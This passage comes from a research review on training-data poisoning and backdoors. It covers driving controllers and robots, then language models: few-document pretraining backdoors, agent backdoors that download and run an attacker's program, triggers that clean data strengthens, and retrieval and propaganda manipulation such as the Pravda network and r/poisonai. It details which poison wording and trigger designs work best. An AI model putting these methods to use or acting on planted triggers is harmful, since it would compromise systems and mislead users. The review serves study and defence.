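In these experiments, researchers used bad weather only to check that some other trigger still worked, although it is an obvious candidate for a natural trigger itself. *BadDreamer* (2026), which attacks models that predict what a car's camera will see next, uses a delivery rider in yellow as the trigger. Its poisoned clips show the rider in sun, rain and darkness so that the model does not tie the trigger to one kind of light. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a coordinated manoeuvre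 by other vehicles, and the poisoned response is a sudden left turn. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the trigger still worked in simulated fog and on simulated wet roads.

The trigger closest to a true abnormal condition appears in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (2023). It is a certain combination of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and it makes the car accelerate into the one in front. In the paper, an attacker drives the car ahead to create that combination, but ordinary traffic could also create it. Together, the experiments show that a model can learn a harmful response to almost any recognisable condition, but they do not measure how easily an attacker could use a real emergency as the trigger.

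### Why acceptance tests miss the fault

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) calls a backdoor stealthy if the poisoned controller performs about as well as a clean one in ordinary operation. A test of average performance is nearly useless for detecting such a backdoor. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the two robots differed by two percentage points. A tester would need about 3,500 runs of each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the tester would know only that one robot was slightly worse, which could have many causes.

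As with the sticky note on the stop sign, more testing helps only if the tests include the trigger. If the trigger occurs on one trip in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that it will not appear in a trial of 1,000 trips, and about 30,000 trips are needed for a 95% chance that it appears at least once. Common traffic datasets are no substitute, since the researchers in the two-cone experiment found no example of their cone arrangement in those datasets.

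A deliberate search for accidents can also fail. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a program that looks for manoeuvres that cause crashes, 30 times on each of their two poisoned cruise controllers. In more than 15 hours per controller, it found one crash with PID and none with LQR. At every step, Acero picks the action that brings the cars closest to a collision. The trigger first lets the gap widen and then closes it quickly, so Acero discards it at the start. A different search might find the trigger, so the result is evidence about Acero more than about testing in general.

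### Tests on real machines

Some of these attacks have worked on real equipment, though only on small, slow machines. Burbano and colleagues put a poisoned controller in a robot car that followed another at 1 metre per second. When the leading car varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, half of the attempts ended in a collision, and at 0.5 or more, all did. With a clean controller, the car never collided. Huang and colleagues' robot has a top speed of 0.22 metres per second, and the test vehicle in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) drove indoors at 1 kilometre per hour.

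Attacks that succeed in simulation do not always work on real machines. Huang and colleagues also tried three earlier attacks that other researchers had developed mainly in simulation, and these succeeded in only 21% to 57% of runs on the real robot. The earlier attacks use fixed visual patterns, which look different when the angle or lighting changes. The rhythm of a car's speed differs much less between simulation and reality, which may be why the cruise-control attack transferred so well.

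Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that their victims had no anomaly detection and took no evasive action. A production car may have automatic emergency braking and a driver who can intervene. How much such a safeguard helps depends on whether it is separate from the poisoned model. Huang and colleagues' robot had a laser scanner that the attacker could not influence, but one triggered behaviour was still to drive straight into an obstacle. The scanner's readings went into the same network as the camera images, and training had taught that network to act on the patch.

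## Experiments on language models

A language model learns from far more text than anyone could check. Developers first pretrain it on billions of web pages and other documents, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then fine-tune it on smaller, selected sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

### How many false documents are enough

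Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by their contamination rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. This made large models look safe, because an attacker who needs 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens has to plant 260 million of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rate is the right measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw the most clean text. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and twice as many tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.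 A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

To detect gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict. If a language model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text in which every token had a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Coherent text has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, while random tokens have very high perplexity. The researchers compared each model's responses to 300 ordinary prompts with its responses when they added the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

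With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training set for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Training on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest models did not visibly protect the largest ones.

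The likely reason is that clean text dilutes the training set as a whole but not the documents that contain the trigger. No clean document contains the phrase, so for every model, all the documents that contain it are poisoned. The earlier overflow example had the same structure, except that its log also contained 200 true overflow records. If an attacker wanted to change what a model writes about a common subject, the training set would also contain many true documents about that subject, and the number of poisoned documents needed might then grow with the training set. Souly and colleagues did not test that case.

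The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on examples in which a harmful request followed by a trigger received a helpful answer. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed hardly changed when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers obtained similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

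Further clean training can weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate slowly fell, and its speed of decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the training. They had too few runs to work out the relationship.

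Writing gibberish or German is a simple behaviour that does little harm. Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complex behaviour would need more documents, and whether a backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection, and adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. It argues that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

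### Backdoors that run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to produce a more dangerous behaviour by making agents download and run an attacker's program. Agents are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then turned the models into agents through three further stages of training on clean data.

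They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which might appear in the user's own request. The table gives the share of requests for which the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare symbols as trigger |
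|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than it would in a single use. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is compatible with an average of about 8% per attempt, though the average could be higher. The measure is still reasonable, because a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

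The wording of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. The figures in the table come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note saying that a certain path calls for a certain command. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent reached only 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a stated fact.

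This behaviour appears to need many more than 250 documents. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare symbols worked on only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% at the full rate in the matching run. They made only one run at each reduced rate. They did not test the file-path trigger at those rates, so its minimum is unknown. They also did not vary the size of the training set, so the experiment does not show whether the number of documents needed stays constant for a complex behaviour, as it did for gibberish.

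In the table, larger models are easier to poison, but in another experiment they were less affected after fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added false contributions to public discussions in the pretraining data and measured which of two named entities a model then favoured. In a model with 65 million parameters, contaminating 0.1% of tokens raised the rate of the favoured answer from 55.3% to 73.9%. After instruction tuning, about 40% of this kind of shift remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

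The two results may both be right, because the behaviours differ. Clean fine-tuning includes many questions of the general kind that Graf and colleagues asked, and a larger model may learn more from them. But the clean data never contains the trigger, so the model has almost no occasion to unlearn its response to it. The studies also used different training recipes, however, and neither tested the other's behaviour. Later training can wear away the effect of poisoning only partly, even when it covers a subject close to the poisoned one. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) trained a model on poisoned worked examples of reasoning, then on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the model also lost some of its useful ability.

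### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data makes an attack work, rather than weakening it or, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, leaving it unchanged. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. This copy never answered in German, although an earlier study had shown that a model can pass on a trait through such apparently unrelated data. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the copy answered in German on 72.0% of test questions that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

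Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. With the size of the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the trigger worked best when 30% were poisoned and not at all when every list was. (A different model, Gemma, did learn the trait from 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones, so contrast is not always necessary.)

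Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose that the strength of the trait is a sum of two numbers, one for the task of continuing a list and one for the name Michael. In the poisoned lists, both the task and the name are always present:

task + name = 1

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this. In their account, training tends to favour a solution that puts most of the weight on the task. A question about something else then produces no German, even if it mentions Michael, because the task is absent. The clean lists have the task without the name or the trait, which adds a second equation:

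task = 0

Only one solution remains, with the whole weight on the name. The backdoor now works in any conversation that mentions Michael.

The effect also occurs with images. The researchers trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on data that included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled as 7. The classifier then misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, it misread 60.5%.

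The clean data helped the attack most when it resembled the poisoned data in everything but the trigger and the trait. A plant's log can easily contain a similar mix, with a few false records of an emergency among many true records of similar routine states. Clarke and colleagues did not test plant data. They also found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data is added. But an engineer who trains a model on a suspicious batch alone, sees no harm and adds the batch to the main archive could be making a serious mistake.

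### Learning which sources are reliable

The proofs of indistinguishability describe false records that look exactly like true ones, but many real sources differ visibly, and a data-driven model can learn to use the difference. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in a two-stage experiment.

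In the first stage, 4,000 famous people received meaningless aliases. Some training records defined an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Others contained questions about the alias with their answers, such as that xyz was a queen. Every definition began with one of two random six-character strings, each marking a different source. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the answers, and those from the unreliable source never did.

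The second stage contained only new definitions, with no answers that could support or contradict any source. A third of the definitions had the reliable label, a third the unreliable one, and a third a label the model had never seen. When the researchers then asked the model about the new aliases, it answered better if the definition had come with the reliable label than with the unreliable one. Since the labels were random strings, the model could only have learned the distinction from the first stage, where one source had agreed with the other records.

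The main experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 20 repetitions. The difference was small but statistically clear. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew in larger models. It weakened when the algorithm averaged over more records before adjusting the parameters, and practically disappeared when it averaged over all of them. The effect also appeared in a small language model trained from scratch and in an image model.

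The researchers do not have a complete explanation. One hypothesis concerns the small adjustments that each record makes to the parameters. After the first stage, a definition with the reliable label and its matching answers moved the parameters in more similar directions than a definition with the unreliable label and its answers did, so learning the definition also improved the answers. One result does not fit well with the idea of trust. When asked more directly who an alias was, the model did better with definitions under the new label than with those under the reliable one.

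A label can also help a model learn more from good sources. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on data that was seven-eighths junk and measured how much useful knowledge the models stored. When the junk resembled random facts, storage fell sharply unless training continued for much longer. The researchers then put a special token, similar to a website name such as Wikipedia, in front of every useful document. This recovered much of the loss, even though the models were not told what the token meant. With the token, a model that saw each useful fact 300 times stored as much as a model without junk that saw it 100 times.

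Usefulness in this experiment depended on how often the data covered a subject, not on whether its statements were true. The experiment therefore shows that a model can prioritize sources rich in knowledge it can learn, but not that it can detect falsehood.

Later work with real web text supports the practical value of labels, within limits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each document's web address in front of the text needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without addresses. Quality ratings and topic labels had no such effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that these ratings and labels do help if they are fine-grained enough. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels can make a model worse at tasks with short prompts, because it becomes less able to infer the kind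 of source from a little text. These results concern how fast models learn and how well they perform tasks, not how well they resist false statements.

In all these cases, the model learns a correlation between a label and something else in the training data. This is useful against careless errors. If a forum's claims often contradict other documents, the model can learn less from the forum's next claim, even on a new subject. An imitator can avoid providing such evidence by publishing accurate pages about routine matters for years and only one false page about a rare emergency. The model can then learn more from the false page because the others are accurate. Someone who edits a page on a trusted website gets the site's good label without first building a record of accuracy.

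Krasheninnikov and colleagues produced this failure on a small scale. They varied how reliably the labels indicated that a definition agreed with the answers. When a label was right half the time, the model ignored it, as it should. When the labels were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions under the good label more readily than true definitions under the bad one, even though the training set also contained answers that contradicted the false definitions.

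The correlation may also fail without any deceit. A source can be accurate about routine operation, the subject of most of its statements, but wrong about emergencies. Records can also agree on a false claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a conspiracy theory or common misunderstanding could poison a model because many documents repeat it consistently. A model that has learned to favour sources that appear reliable would then favour those that repeat the error.

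### Conflicting documents at the time of use

Many systems search for documents relevant to a user's question and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Developers can then correct outdated knowledge without retraining the model, but false documents can reach the model through retrieval as well as through training.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for each side and recorded which answer it chose. The model mostly chose the answer supported by the paragraph more relevant to the question. Adding a sentence saying that a paragraph was about the question made the model choose its answer noticeably more often, whereas adding scientific references had little effect or even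 made the model choose it less often. The experiments used models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which are now well behind current ones. They also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge only the text.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and events, so that a model could not know the answer from its training. They attributed each version to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. All 13 models they tested preferred a fact with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. The models evidently learned something like a ranking of sources in training.

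Repetition overturned the ranking. When a social media account's claim appeared twice and a government agency's claim once, every model favoured the social media account. The second copy came from the same account, so it added no evidence, yet it shifted the average preference by 30 percentage points. When two different accounts supported the claim but the text appeared only once, the shift was 6 points. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of supporters. Telling them to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

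The models also rarely declined to answer. Several chose the option "Can't be answered" less than 3% of the time, although the two statements were equally plausible and they had no way to decide between them. The most cautious model, a version of Qwen, gave this option an average probability of 59.4% when no sources were named. Schuster and colleagues tested only open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in English and without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models that reason before they answer may handle repetition better.

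*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found a similar weakness when it gave models evidence of varying quality. Their stated confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable some of it was. According to *EvidentialRAG* (2026), models often accept convincing outside evidence, but they may also favour evidence that partly agrees with what they learned in training. A model may therefore be more likely to accept a false document if its training data already contained part of the same error.

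The search step can fail before the model compares any sources. Search software commonly ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a clinical guideline and an AI-written post on the same subject can match equally well. An attacker can exploit this by writing documents to match a particular question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an attack in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. If all the retrieved documents come from the attacker, they don't conflict, and a model that prefers credible sources has none to choose from.

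A model can quote a false source accurately, so better citation does not solve this problem. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the choice this leaves a public service. It can search only a collection it trusts, which will not cover every question, or search the open web and accept uneven quality. A small collection is least likely to cover unusual questions, so a service may have to rely on the open web for the questions where few independent documents are available to expose a false one.

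### Misbehaviour under conditions absent from training

Every poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments contains the attacker's phrase, so a search of the training data for unusual phrases might find it. Other experiments have produced misbehaviour under conditions that no training example contained, because the model generalised from the examples it was trained on.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every recipe with fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. When 20% of the recipes contained fish, the model gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions, such as how to make money quickly. The researchers then changed the questions slightly. When the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned,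 as were 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. No training example concerned fishing trips or jobs at sea, so the model had extended its bad behaviour from fish recipes to other subjects connected with the sea.

The requested format of an answer can also act as a cue. In a second experiment, researchers trained models on a mix of computer code with security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked it to format its answers as a Python string. In other runs, they trained models first on the flawed code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. These models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

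Developers sometimes try to contain such effects by placing an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour before each bad training example, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and does not show it elsewhere. This largely worked on ordinary prompts, but Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions of a similar form could trigger the behaviour, even if they had the opposite meaning. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen the association. They trained a model on examples of cheating on a test, each with an instruction to care only about passing. When the model was trained only on these examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure was 15.7%.

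Betley and colleagues named a related kind of attack "inductive backdoors" in 2025. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats one of their experiments, in which the training data paired dates in 2027 with Israeli dishes and dates from 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. Each example is harmless, but when a prompt began with a date in 2027 and asked for the best intelligence agency in the world, the model favoured Israel's Mossad. In training, the year had appeared only with questions about food.

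These backdoors may also be harder to recognise inside a model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that several conventional backdoors shared a small set of internal features, and that suppressing those features often stopped the misbehaviour. In the model trained on dates and dishes, the shared features were not strongly active, and suppressing them did not reliably help. Only two features controlled the behaviour consistently, and both concerned Hebrew text and Israel.

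In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. The model then began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Smaller open models showed the effect only weakly. Clarke and colleagues built on this experiment and strengthened the effect by attaching the name Michael to 600 examples with old bird names and adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users. In Qwen3-8B, the share of old-fashioned answers to questions from Michael rose from 8.1% to 71.9%.

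Models do not always generalise this far. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger was a reference to a numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests of 42 variations showed a narrower response. Souly and colleagues likewise found that phrases resembling their trigger rarely activated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, however, worked about as well on paths absent from the poisoned documents as on paths present in them (92.0% and 92.2% of requests, respectively, at one stage of training).

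The variety of the training examples may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues used many paths with one element in common, and Dubiński and colleagues used recipes for 3,000 fish dishes, whereas training on a fixed phrase does little to make a model respond to anything else. If so, accidental poisoning could generalise more widely than many planted triggers, because the errors of a faulty instrument or a careless writer usually take many forms but share a cause. Nobody has yet tested this directly. To check a model for such behaviour, a developer would have to vary the test questions by subject, date and format, since a list of phrases from the training data would not include the conditions that trigger it.

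## Incidents and surveys

Experimenters in a laboratory know which records they falsified, but when a model in use behaves badly, someone has to work out the cause afterwards, often without the training data. The best-documented case was accidental, and the people involved noticed it only because one of their models consisted of rules they could read.

### Asthma as protection against pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

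The data did contain this pattern, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides (Caruana, 2017), adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. The model had attributed the benefit of this care to asthma itself.

Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 30% would die if doctors sent them home, but intensive care reduces this to 5%, and all of them receive it. Then

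deaths among asthmatics in the records = 5%

deaths among asthmatics if sent home = 30%

A model fitted to the records learns the first figure, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs the second, which the records don't contain. If the model decided admissions, it would rank asthmatics as safer than the average patient and send them home, and six times as many would die.

More records from the same hospitals would not correct the error. A hospital where asthma itself protects patients and one where intensive care protects asthmatics can produce the same log, just as plants A and B did. The project recorded 46 items about each patient, from age to chest X-ray findings, but not the treatment that followed. Recording treatment would not help either if every asthmatic received intensive care, because the log would still contain no asthmatics who went without it.

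Ordinary testing is misleading here too. The asthmatics in the test data also received intensive care, so a model with the asthma rule predicts their survival correctly, and removing the rule would probably lower its score. Whether the rule is an error depends on what the model is for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) writes that such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict how many patients will die under present care, whereas a hospital needs to know what would happen if it changed that care.

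The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression, a simpler model in which anyone can see and change the weight given to asthma. Nobody was harmed, so the case is a near miss.

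Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. It learned the same asthma pattern and two that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The model also revealed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients the rate was recorded as zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal.

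### Plant records made while operators intervene

Plant operators also act when they expect trouble. Suppose a compressor breaks down in 3% of ordinary weeks. It would break down in 40% of weeks with an overheated bearing if nobody intervened, but the operators always slow it down, which cuts the rate to 1%. A model trained on the plant's log to predict breakdowns from bearing temperature will associate a hot bearing with a lower risk of breakdown. If a controller then uses this model to decide when to slow the compressor, it will leave the compressor running at full speed when a bearing is hot.

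In the distillation example from 1991, the log contained the operators' action, but the engineer's model was wrong about the reason for it. Here the action may be missing from the log. Recording the compressor's speed would help, since the model could then learn that a hot, slow compressor is safe, but it would still have no example of a hot, fast one. Caruana and colleagues point out that in medicine it is usually unethical to withhold care to collect the missing cases. Few plant managers would let a compressor fail to collect theirs.

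A detector trained only on normal data can pick up the error in another way. If engineers count every week without a breakdown as normal, 99 of the 100 hot weeks enter the training data, and the detector learns to treat hot bearings as normal. The temperature readings are accurate, but the label "normal" is misleading for weeks when operators only just prevented a failure.

Online retraining could even make a good alarm unreliable. If the alarm sounds in all 100 hot weeks and operators respond each time, 99 of the alarms precede no breakdown and look false. A model retrained on these outcomes learns to stop raising them. No published investigation appears to trace an industrial accident to this mechanism, so the argument for plants relies on the medical case and the arithmetic.

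### Tay

The usual example of deliberate poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, it was posting racist and offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted that the company had overlooked this type of attack.

It is less clear that anyone poisoned Tay's training. PCWorld reported that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had typed "repeat after me" followed by something offensive, and that Tay both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Only adding it to the vocabulary would be poisoning. Repeating it would be a finished system's response to a false input, and would stop as soon as Microsoft removed the feature. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's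 Twitter Rants* said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits repetition better than learning. But eWeek also reported that Tay went from parroting users to producing offensive messages of its own. The case shows that a coordinated group can make a public chatbot misbehave within hours, but without technical details from Microsoft, it does not show that the group changed what the model had learned.

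### Two audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin figures in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. Several organisations therefore concluded that its real audience is AI systems.

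For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that a Moscow-based network had spread. A third of the answers repeated the claim. Several weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and found a far smaller share of answers repeating false claims.

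| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating or supporting a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much more in how often chatbots repeated the network's claims (33.55% versus 5%) than in how often they linked to the network. Exposure to its pages therefore probably explains little of the difference in repetition.

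Differences in scoring explain some of the gap. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. The questions also differed. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. Prompts of the last kind could have produced a total of 33.3% on their own if the chatbots had given in to every one. Some false answers came from other prompts, since six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of the plain question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" But the overall figure combines all three kinds of prompt, so it does not show how often an ordinary user would receive a false answer.

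The lower figure also has weaknesses. Alyukov and colleagues put each question to four copies of each chatbot in each of two countries. Three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again, so the 416 answers contain much less information than 416 independent tests would. The test also came after NewsGuard had published its findings, and five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, so the chatbots may have found corrections online that did not exist earlier.

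Alyukov and colleagues attribute the false answers to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were responses to questions that the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if the network had shaped the models in general, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

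These findings are good evidence about which questions are risky, but weaker evidence that nobody manipulated the chatbots. A flood of articles on every subject will mainly affect answers on subjects that no other source covers, whether or not the publisher aimed at those gaps. An article in Lawfare describes disinformation that exploits data voids in this way. The researchers accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it republishes mainstream stories as readily as obscure ones.

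Data voids are vulnerable in the same way as the overflow records in the earlier example, and reliable text on other subjects does little to protect them.

The results also suggest that the Pravda network was not the only source of false answers. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, but Copilot provided nearly all the links to Pravda sites. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini may have relied on other pages, its training, or the wording of the question.

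### Search results and trained models

The audits mostly concern pages that chatbots had just retrieved, not what the models had learned in training. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. That is far too short a time for an article to have entered the training data of a model already in public use.

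A search service can block a website immediately, although NewsGuard warns that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains and that the same claims also appear elsewhere. By contrast, a claim that a model has learned stays in its parameters until further training changes them.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, looked for signs that propaganda had also entered training. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These articles are still a tiny share of the archive, as each monthly release contains about two billion items.

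A model does not necessarily learn from a page just because the page is in the Common Crawl archive. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. Most of the Pravda articles are newer than the model's training data, so DFRLab used older propaganda instead. The model completed a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

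DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT article shows that some of it passed through Meta's filters and into a model. However, a model that can recite the RT text might still describe the claim as false when a user asks about it, and the test did not cover this. The tested model's training data was from 2023, so the result is also limited evidence about the models that people use in late 2026.

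False text can also enter training data through more reliable sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites, so a developer who blocks those sites but trains on Wikipedia may still take in their claims. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the network and other websites under EU sanctions from its training data.

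### The poisoning groups of 2026

In January 2026, Reddit users created r/poisonai, a forum where members post absurd claims, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after JD Vance bit him. A website that looked like a local news station, WKNA49, then presented the story as fact.

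Later that month, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI feature, Search Assist, told users that Trump and Vance were dead, citing WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

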